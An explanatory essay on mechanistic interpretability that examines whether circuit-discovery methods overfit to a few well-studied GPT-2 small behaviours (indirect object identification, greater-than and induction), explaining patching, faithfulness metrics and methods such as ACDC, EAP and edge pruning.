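# Streetlight effects from developing interpretability methods on a few GPT-2 circuits

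## What is a reference circuit, and what is the streetlight worry?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, with the aim of explaining its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have built many tools for this, but to check a new one they need a case where someone has already worked out the answer. Such cases are scarce for language models, so researchers keep using the same few behaviours. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 41. In induction, it continues a sequence that has already occurred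 once in the text. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

A published account of the parts of a model that carry out one of these behaviours can serve as a reference circuit. Researchers run a new method on the same behaviour and see how well it does. This is convenient and gives different groups a common benchmark. But the researchers who worked out the IOI circuit have said they chose that behaviour largely because it looked easy to interpret, and a method that does well on easy cases may not do well on harder ones.

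### Inside the model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training rewards good predictions but leaves open how the model arrives at them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) stresses that we can infer little about a model's mechanisms from the simplicity of its training objective.

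GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. A component in an early layer can write information to the stream, and a component in a later layer can read it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into logits.

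Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward blocks) do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can copy information from "Mary" to the final "to" of the IOI sentence, where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. MLPs transform the information at each token position separately.

Researchers have made much more progress on attention heads than on MLPs. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on toy transformers without MLPs, partly because they had made so little progress on understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

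### Circuits and how researchers test them

A model can be described as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to carry out one particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example in a language model. It traces the IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which together detect the repeated name and copy the other name to the output. The circuit makes up 1.1 percent of the model's heads when each head is counted separately at each token position. It does not include the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running unchanged, but they found that the model could not do the task when every MLP after the first layer was disabled.

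The main technique for finding such components is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the numbers each component outputs. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. She repeats this for every component of interest.

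The Louvre sentence is a counterfactual input, a prompt altered in one respect, and the choice of alteration determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out components that track the language of the text. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" flips the right answer, while changing it to "Alice" leaves no name repeated, so the experiment also finds the components that detect repetition. The experiment misses components that the change doesn't affect, however much they contribute to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports conclusions only about the prompts in the experiment.

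To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate, or disable, everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A crude way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the usual one. Another option is to substitute the component's output on a counterfactual input. Wang and colleagues instead used the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is. They didn't average over the IOI sentences themselves because those all repeat a name, and the average would have kept that information, which the task depends on.

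They then needed a number to measure whether the behaviour survives. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences. On a sentence with exactly that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scores higher than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, but its average probability is only 49 percent, with most of the remainder going to words that are neither name. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, and the IOI circuit doesn't explain how the model determines whether a name should come next.

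Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit keeps. Wang and colleagues simply compared the two logit differences. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the result fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13 percent, which is where the often-repeated figure of 87 percent comes from. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a formula that also takes account of a baseline:

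f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 for the full network, 3.3 for the circuit, and 0.5 for the empty circuit. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 percent of the logit difference lost by ablating every component. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it matches the full network.

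Scores above 1 are also possible, and they indicate a problem with the explanation. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. If the circuit leaves them out, its logit difference in the invented example might rise to 4.7, giving an f of 1.2. The circuit would then outperform the model because it omits something the model does.

A circuit can score exactly 1 on faithfulness and still be incomplete. If a model contains two identical mechanisms running side by side, either of which is enough, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other. For this reason Wang and colleagues also asked for completeness (the circuit still behaves like the model when the same parts are knocked out of both) and minimality (the circuit has no idle parts). All of these measurements depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024),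 in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure, even though seemingly small changes in procedure can shift the score substantially.

Researchers can use a published circuit as a reference in two ways. They can check whether a new algorithm selects the same components as the published account, which makes sense only if the account is right. Or they can ignore the published components, run the algorithm on the same sentences, and measure the faithfulness of whatever it selects. The second method doesn't require the published circuit to be right, but it still tests the algorithm on one narrow set of sentences. The IOI circuit has been the most common reference, and Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model.

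### Under the streetlight

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is there, although he dropped them somewhere else. In a post that accompanied their paper, the IOI researchers called their own work "streetlight interpretability". They wrote that they had looked for tasks on which they expected to succeed, and that this creates selection pressure for behaviours that are easy to interpret. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might most want to understand.

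They had sensible reasons for choosing IOI. The task is algorithmic, meaning that a short rule gives the answer. A model that follows such a rule has to compute discrete steps, which are more likely to leave discrete components for a researcher to find. Such a task is also more likely to have a single circuit behind it, rather than several that vary from sentence to sentence. Much of what language models do may not be like this. The same researchers suspected that most behaviours come from many correlations and rules of thumb, spread over many components that each contribute a little.

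Before the paper came out, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they did the work, published its selection criteria in an appeal for more behaviours to study, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. The team asked for tasks that occur in ordinary training text, that GPT-2 small can do, and that follow a simple heuristic, ideally one that a programmer could write as a Python function. Induction was among the best fits. The model had to give the right answer a high enough probability, but that answer didn't have to be its top guess. The criteria were therefore stricter about how simple the rule was than about how reliably the model followed it.

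These facts are undisputed, but their implications are less clear, partly because the streetlight worry tends to combine the claims that the tasks are unrepresentative, that researchers have fitted their methods to them, and that readers trust those methods too much elsewhere. Each claim can be true without the next. Wang and colleagues defended narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms in biology. The comparison is fair, because geneticists learned a great deal from fruit flies that holds for other species, even though fruit flies aren't typical animals. Unrepresentative tasks can likewise produce sound methods, and even a typical task could produce bad ones if everybody tuned their methods to it for years.

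The first question is whether the studied behaviours are representative. The selection criteria show that researchers looked for easy cases, but not how much other cases differ. To find out, researchers would have to choose behaviours for another reason, such as practical importance, and see whether the mechanisms are as compact and as dependent on attention heads. If they found no compact circuit, they wouldn't know whether the behaviour has none or the method missed it. The choice of model also limits which behaviours researchers can study. When Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, it got 92 percent of IOI prompts right, but only 6 percent of simple multiple-choice questions and no addition problems, so researchers can't use it to study how a model does those last two tasks well. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, most detailed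 circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

The claim about fitted methods is that they overfit to a benchmark, which can happen without anyone cheating. A team tries several versions of an algorithm and publishes the one that does best on IOI, and other teams build on that version. Mueller and colleagues warn of this "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and they included two tasks in their benchmark because earlier work had not studied them closely. Fitting can also happen at the design stage. Patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled way, and a sentence template with slots for names can generate thousands of them. Such pairs are much harder to write for a model's tendency to flatter its users.

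Lower scores on new tasks would not prove overfitting, because the new tasks may simply be harder. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on IOI and method B scores 0.8. If they score 0.6 and 0.5 on a new task, the task is harder but A still leads. If they instead score 0.5 and 0.6, A's lead may have been specific to IOI, and the same reversal on several unrelated tasks would be strong evidence of overfitting. Mueller and colleagues hold back a private test set of fresh IOI sentences with unfamiliar names, which would expose a method fitted to particular names but not one fitted to the kind of mechanism that IOI has.

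Evidence of misplaced trust has to come from readers and users, since the original authors were fairly careful. Wang and colleagues presented their result as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, but they also listed what they had not understood, including the MLPs, and noted that GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. It would count as evidence if a researcher accepted a method's account of a behaviour with no known circuit and gave the method's score on IOI as the reason, or if a developer relied on such an account in judging whether a model is safe. Whether that trust is excessive depends on how well the method performs on such behaviours, so nobody can settle this claim from citations alone.

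## How do the three circuits work, and what makes them easy to find?

In all three behaviours, attention heads carry information about an earlier token to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The behaviours differ mainly in how the model then uses that information. In induction, it repeats a token that appeared earlier in the prompt. In IOI, it avoids one name and copies the other. In greater-than, it turns a year into a range of later years. Induction is the simplest, and its parts also appear in the IOI circuit.

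### Induction

In the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the tokenizer splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The continuation is "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the prompt.

To see how a model gets there, we need a little more detail about attention heads. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in proportion to those weights:

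output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and W_O is a learned matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream. When the weight A_ij is large, researchers say the head attends to token j. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values and W_O determine what the head copies.

A head that matched "Durs" with "Durs" would attend to the earlier "Durs", which is one token too early. Elhage and colleagues showed how two-layer models avoid this problem. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "ley", it adds information to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Durs". In the second layer, an induction head forms a query at the second "Durs". Because the keys now contain information about the preceding token, the query best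 matches the key at the first "ley". The induction head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the logit for "ley".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another. K-composition requires two layers of attention, and they found no induction heads in one-layer models. A one-layer model can learn from its training data that certain tokens tend to follow others, but induction works even for tokens without such a pattern in the training data. They tested this on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

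*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned that check into a definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The paper defines the heads by behaviour because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. A head can therefore qualify as an induction head before anyone has traced how it works.

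Olsson and colleagues also proposed that looser versions of the same mechanism account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They rated their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

Papers that test circuit discovery methods often list induction beside IOI and greater-than, but the three tests don't always use the same model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works back from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. They ran it on GPT-2 small for IOI and greater-than, but for induction they used a model with two layers of eight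 heads and no MLPs. At the level of detail they used, that model has 305 connections and GPT-2 small has 32,923.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) had already identified head 0.0 of this small model as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. ACDC found the same three heads. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head of the second layer.

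The small model is also simpler than GPT-2 because information about token positions never enters its residual stream, although its heads can use that information to compute attention. In GPT-2 it does enter the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such models have a second way to implement induction. A method can score well on the small model without being tested on that alternative.

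### Indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be completed by a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues assign the 26 heads of their circuit to seven classes, most of which carry out some part of this rule.

They found the heads by starting at the output and working backwards. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output along one chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. They took the replacement activations from the same three-name sentences they used for ablation. When they patched each head's direct route to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers made a large difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back towards the input.

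The IOI circuit begins at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", and their output signals that the name has occurred before and where. Four induction heads provide much the same information in two steps. First, two previous-token heads mark "went" as the word that came after "John". The induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". In ordinary induction this would make "went" a likelier next word, but later heads in the IOI circuit use the output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the model converts the induction output into this pointer.

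Wang and colleagues checked that some of these heads behave as their names suggest outside IOI sentences. On sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, the two previous-token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in GPT-2 small. Two of the four induction heads were among the five with the highest induction scores. The other two, which they call fuzzy, have more diffuse attention patterns.

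Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then move the information about the repeated name from the second "John" to the final "to". They attend from "to" to the second "John", and their output feeds into the queries of the next heads in the chain, the three name movers. This makes the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy that name to the output.

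Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, then converted that output into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

A further experiment looked at what the S-inhibition heads transmit, which could be the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is the same but its first occurrence is where "Mary" used to be. With outputs from such sentences, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Across six combinations of altered names and positions, this formula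 fitted the results with a mean error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position information is the original and −1 when it is swapped. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, so GPT-2 small mostly avoids a place in the sentence rather than a particular name. The rule about discarding a repeated name leaves this out.

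The two remaining classes don't correspond to any step of the rule. Two negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large errors when its answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers when they disabled all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which do not normally move "Mary" to the output, had taken over the copying. Only four of them closely resemble the regular name movers, and one attends to the second "John" and makes the model less likely to output that name. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, produced this redundancy, but they didn't test that explanation.

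Backup heads make circuits harder to find by ablation. A researcher who disabled the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter. The circuit also looks different after an ablation, so the list of components depends partly on what the researcher has already disabled.

### Greater-than

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has no single right answer. Any two-digit token from 42 to 99 will do, which makes 58 valid continuations. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, therefore measured the model's performance as a difference in total probability, where s is the start year and p_y is the probability of year y:

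probability difference = Σ_{y > s} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ s} p_y

The result ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averages 0.817 over 10,000 prompts, and its top choice was valid every time. Its probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the model learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

For a contrasting prompt, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to 01. If a component normally helps raise the probability of years after 41, its activation from the "1701" prompt will instead raise the probability of years after 01, including 40 wrong ones. The probability difference then falls, and the size of the fall measures how much the component matters.

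The largest direct effects on the output came from MLPs 8 to 11, the last four in the model. But these MLPs process only the final token, "17", and the start year, "41", is several tokens earlier. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the final position to "41" and move information about the start year to that position. Their output favours "41" over every other token in the vocabulary, so on their own these heads would promote a wrong answer.

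The MLPs convert "41" into the years above it. MLP 8 mostly provides information to the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14 percent, while patching its routes through the other MLPs lowered it by 39 percent. MLP 10 shows the reverse pattern, with drops of 56 percent for the direct route and 16 percent for the indirect one. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years.

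Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Patching most of them had almost no effect. No single neuron computes greater-than, because each neuron always favours the same set of years and only the strength of its contribution changes with the prompt. Summing several neurons' contributions can move the cutoff. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and adding more sharpens it.

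To test the whole circuit, they gave it the normal prompts and ran the rest of the model on the "01" prompts. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89 percent of the full model's. When they swapped the inputs, it was −0.366.

The experiments locate the computation but don't show how the MLPs perform it. Hanna and colleagues found that the model represents the years in numerical order, which could have explained the computation, but removing the dimensions that carry this order hardly changed performance. The MLPs might instead work like a lookup table, with a memorised list of later years for each start year. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability with numbers.

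### The traits that make them easy

Several features of these behaviours make a researcher's job easier, though not every behaviour has all of them.

| Trait | Induction | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many tokens are valid (58 for a start year of 41) |
| Easy contrasting prompt | Yes: change the earlier occurrence | Yes: use three different names | Yes: change the start year to 01 |
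| Answer copied from the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few components | 3 of 16 heads, in a model without MLPs | 26 of 144 heads, with MLPs unexamined | 7 of 144 heads and 4 of 12 MLPs |
| Near-perfect model accuracy | Conmy and colleagues score the match to the full model's predictions, not accuracy | 99.3% if the choice is between the two names; the right name's average probability is 49% | Top choice valid on every prompt |

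The first two traits come from the prompts as much as from the behaviours. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and filled them with names, places and objects that are each one token long, so that every word lines up when they average or swap activations. Hanna and colleagues had to leave out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer treats "1700" as one token. The token "17" is therefore never followed by "00" in normal text, and the model would not be expected to predict it. Round years and names longer than one token both appear in ordinary writing, but prompts that contain them are harder to patch.

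A contrasting prompt is useful only if the researcher can say which token decides the answer. In greater-than it is "41", in IOI it is the second "John", and in induction it is whichever token followed the repeated token's first occurrence. The researcher can replace any of these tokens without changing the length of the prompt, then follow the effect to the final position. Many behaviours don't depend on a single token.

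Copying helps because the information stays recognisable along the way. If a head attends to "Mary" and its output favours "Mary", a researcher can reasonably guess its function after a few plots. The same is true of part of greater-than, where the heads' output favours "41". Hanna and colleagues could not fully explain the transformation that follows, although they could see its result in each MLP's output. Greater-than is therefore easy to locate but harder to understand than the other two circuits.

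A circuit's size depends on how you count its components. The IOI circuit contains 18 percent of the model's heads if each head counts once, but Wang and colleagues count differently and report 1.1 percent. In the versions that Conmy and colleagues built to test ACDC, the IOI circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges, or about 3 percent, and the greater-than circuit has 262, or under 1 percent.

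Researchers also decide which heads to include in a circuit. Wang and colleagues kept a head as a backup if its effect exceeded 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup or fuzzy ones, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. By that measure it was no worse than the larger circuit, although it was easier to show that it was incomplete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the IOI circuit at 18 heads, the number left without the eight backups.

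High accuracy matters because patching measures drops in performance, and performance can't drop as far if the model already fails often. On IOI, GPT-2 small is highly accurate only when choosing between the two names.

### Are the circuits attention-dominated?

One of the three reference circuits is attention-dominated, meaning that attention heads do nearly all the computation. That description is doubtful for another and wrong for the third. It therefore doesn't support a streetlight worry about all three circuits. If it did fit them all, tools developed only on these circuits would have been tested little on MLPs, which, according to Elhage and colleagues, hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

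In the version of induction that Conmy and colleagues used, the small model has no MLPs, so any circuit in it must consist of attention heads. The result therefore doesn't show whether MLPs contribute to induction in GPT-2 small.

The published IOI circuit consists of heads because Wang and colleagues chose to leave the MLPs running. The model fails at the task without the 11 MLPs after the first, but it still did well when they disabled any single one of those. These results don't show whether several MLPs do work specific to IOI and can substitute for one another, or whether a model missing 11 of its 12 MLPs is too damaged to do much of anything. When Conmy and colleagues turned the circuit into a set of edges, they included all the connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, so an algorithm that selects MLPs on IOI can still agree with their reference.

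Even so, attention seems to matter more in IOI than in some other behaviours of the same model. Conmy and colleagues describe an ACDC analysis of how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". MLPs mattered more there, relative to attention heads, than in IOI.

Greater-than is the clear exception. Haklay and colleagues list its circuit as eight heads and four MLPs, though the text of the original paper names only seven heads. On either count, the circuit includes a third of the model's MLPs but only about 5 percent of its heads. Hanna and colleagues also traced the circuit back to the components that process the start year before the heads move it. This added three heads and MLPs 0 to 3, for a total of eight of the 12 MLPs. The MLPs also do the comparison itself, using the year that the heads deliver.

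A method tested on greater-than therefore has to find MLPs as well as attention heads, but only as whole units. Each MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. An algorithm can select MLP 10 and match the published circuit exactly without showing how those neurons pick out the years after 41.

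## Why did these circuits become the standard test?

Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022 as a finding about GPT-2 small. A year later, Conmy and colleagues used it to test whether they could automate the slowest part of circuit research, comparing their automated results with work done by hand.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, describes a routine that most circuit studies follow. A researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that elicit it and chooses a metric to measure it. She decides how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLPs or into single neurons. She then repeatedly patches components and connections, removing whatever the behaviour doesn't need. ACDC automates only the patching. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour and work out what the remaining components do.

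### ACDC and the answer key

ACDC starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the activation on that edge with its value from a counterfactual input, and measures how far the model's predictions move. It deletes the edge for good if

D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far H's predictions over the whole vocabulary are from G's and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the remaining graph has a divergence of 0.050. ACDC deletes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.054, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.080. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. ACDC never reconsiders a deleted edge, so the order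 in which it tries edges can affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* scored its algorithm, ACDC, by treating published circuits as the right answers. The true-positive rate is the share of the published edges that ACDC finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. Running ACDC at many values of its threshold τ gives many pairs of rates, which form the ROC curve. The area under this curve is 1 for an algorithm that perfectly separates published edges from the rest and about 0.5 for one that guesses.

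ACDC's best-known result, on the greater-than task, shows why both the true-positive and false-positive rates are necessary. ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier work had found by hand, so the false-positive rate was zero. But the ACDC paper's version of the published circuit has 262 edges, so the true-positive rate was only 26 percent. The 68 edges did include all five types of component in the published account.

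Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC in this way on five behaviours. Two were IOI and greater-than. A third was the docstring task, in which a small attention-only model fills in argument names in Python documentation. The other two came from tiny transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance.

They had no complete published circuit for induction, so they plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges. They pointed out that this method doesn't depend on earlier work being right, whereas their "ground truth" for the other language tasks came from researchers who often reported gaps in their own understanding.

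### Faster methods, mostly the same tasks

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), approximates the effect of patching an edge as

effect ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where e_clean and e_corr are the activations on the edge for the normal and the counterfactual prompt, and L is a measure such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which L changes as the activation changes, and EAP multiplies it by the size of the change. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring ones.

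Syed and colleagues reused ACDC's scoring protocol and three of its tasks (IOI, greater-than and docstring). EAP had the larger area under the curve on average, although ACDC scored higher on one of the three. They then compared EAP's estimates with the effects of real patching on the docstring task and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). They were surprised that a rough approximation to patching had outperformed an algorithm that does the patching itself. A method can evidently agree well with a published circuit while estimating the effects of individual edges badly.

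*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed one cause of the bad estimates. If L is flat at the normal activation, the gradient there is close to zero and EAP scores the edge near zero, even if replacing the activation would change the output a lot. The paper's version, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several blends of the normal and counterfactual inputs, and five blends were enough.

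They also changed the main measure from overlap with published circuits to faithfulness, so they could include tasks without a published circuit. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, including IOI, greater-than and gender bias, which others had already studied. The other three were naming the country that goes with a capital, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". They left out several published tasks that GPT-2 small can't do.

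Testing on a wider range of tasks affected the conclusion, because IOI and greater-than alone would have made EAP's weakness look minor. On greater-than, small EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's. On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off near 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching passed 0.8. On subject-verb agreement, however, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential connection from the input to the first MLP.

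Edge pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes the normal activation with the counterfactual one. Instead of scoring edges separately, it uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights together, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many weights as possible towards 0. It then rounds each weight, and the edges with a weight of 1 form the circuit. Adjusting the weights together lets the method account for edges that matter only in combination.

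Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning on IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, along with two Tracr models. They kept separate prompts for testing, whereas earlier papers had mostly scored methods on the prompts used to find the circuit. They also ran two versions of IOI. With a single sentence template, edge pruning was only competitive with the older methods, except at very small circuit sizes. With 30 templates, its circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's and had 2.65 times fewer edges. They then applied edge pruning to Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, where there was no published circuit to compare against.

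Several people worked on more than one of these papers. Conmy co-wrote the IOI, ACDC and EAP papers, Hanna was first author of the greater-than and EAP-IG papers, and Variengien worked on both IOI and greater-than. People naturally try a new method first on a circuit they know well and already have code for, so familiarity probably helped to establish these tasks, alongside any deliberate decision about what makes a good benchmark.

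### Answer key, dataset or sanity check

When researchers report that a method "works on IOI", they may mean that it recovered the published circuit, or only that it found some circuit that is faithful on IOI sentences. They also use IOI as a sanity check, testing a method on this familiar case before trying it elsewhere.

Recovery and faithfulness can come apart, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) found when they tested CircuitKIT, a software library that collects 13 circuit discovery methods, and described it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the published circuit:

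| Method | Faithfulness when patching the rest | Faithfulness when zeroing the rest | Share of published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

CD-T traces how much each component contributes to the prediction, without using gradients. It is among the most faithful methods here when IOI is used only as a dataset. Judged against the published circuit as an answer key, it fails completely because it found none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which the key doesn't contain. The faithfulness test is not very demanding, though, because the same setting kept 70 percent of the components in the library's other experiments.

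CircuitKIT also uses IOI as a sanity check. Its introductory example runs IOI on GPT-2 in a few minutes, so a new user can see the software working. Seth and colleagues have tested six of its 13 methods on several model families. They label the other seven as research methods because they have validated those only on IOI in GPT-2. Such a label makes the sanity check harmless because users can see how little the result covers.

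Makelov, Lange and Nanda also used IOI in 2024 to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features in the hope that each will stand for one concept. They relied on earlier findings about what information the circuit uses, such as names and their positions, rather than on a list of its heads. They constructed features for that information directly and compared the autoencoders' features with them.

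### The habit in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rely on these tasks, for various reasons. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) injects noise into the model's components and learns how much each one can tolerate, so discovery doesn't need counterfactual prompts. The researchers chose GPT-2 because it is a classic model for circuit research, and IOI and greater-than so that they could compare their method fairly with earlier ones. They used both tasks to check the method's results against known circuits and to measure faithfulness. IBCircuit recovered the IOI heads better than the alternatives but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. The researchers suggest this may be because greater-than has no single right answer.

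*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a discovery method on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the components it selects consistently. This guarantees that the circuit will stay the same if a limited number of prompts change. The language experiments use greater-than and two versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, and the main text gives no particular argument for that choice. On prompts like those used for discovery, the full model, the ordinary circuits and the certified circuits all reached 100 percent accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the methods. The remaining comparison was size, and the certified circuits had 38 to 75 percent fewer edges than the ordinary ones.

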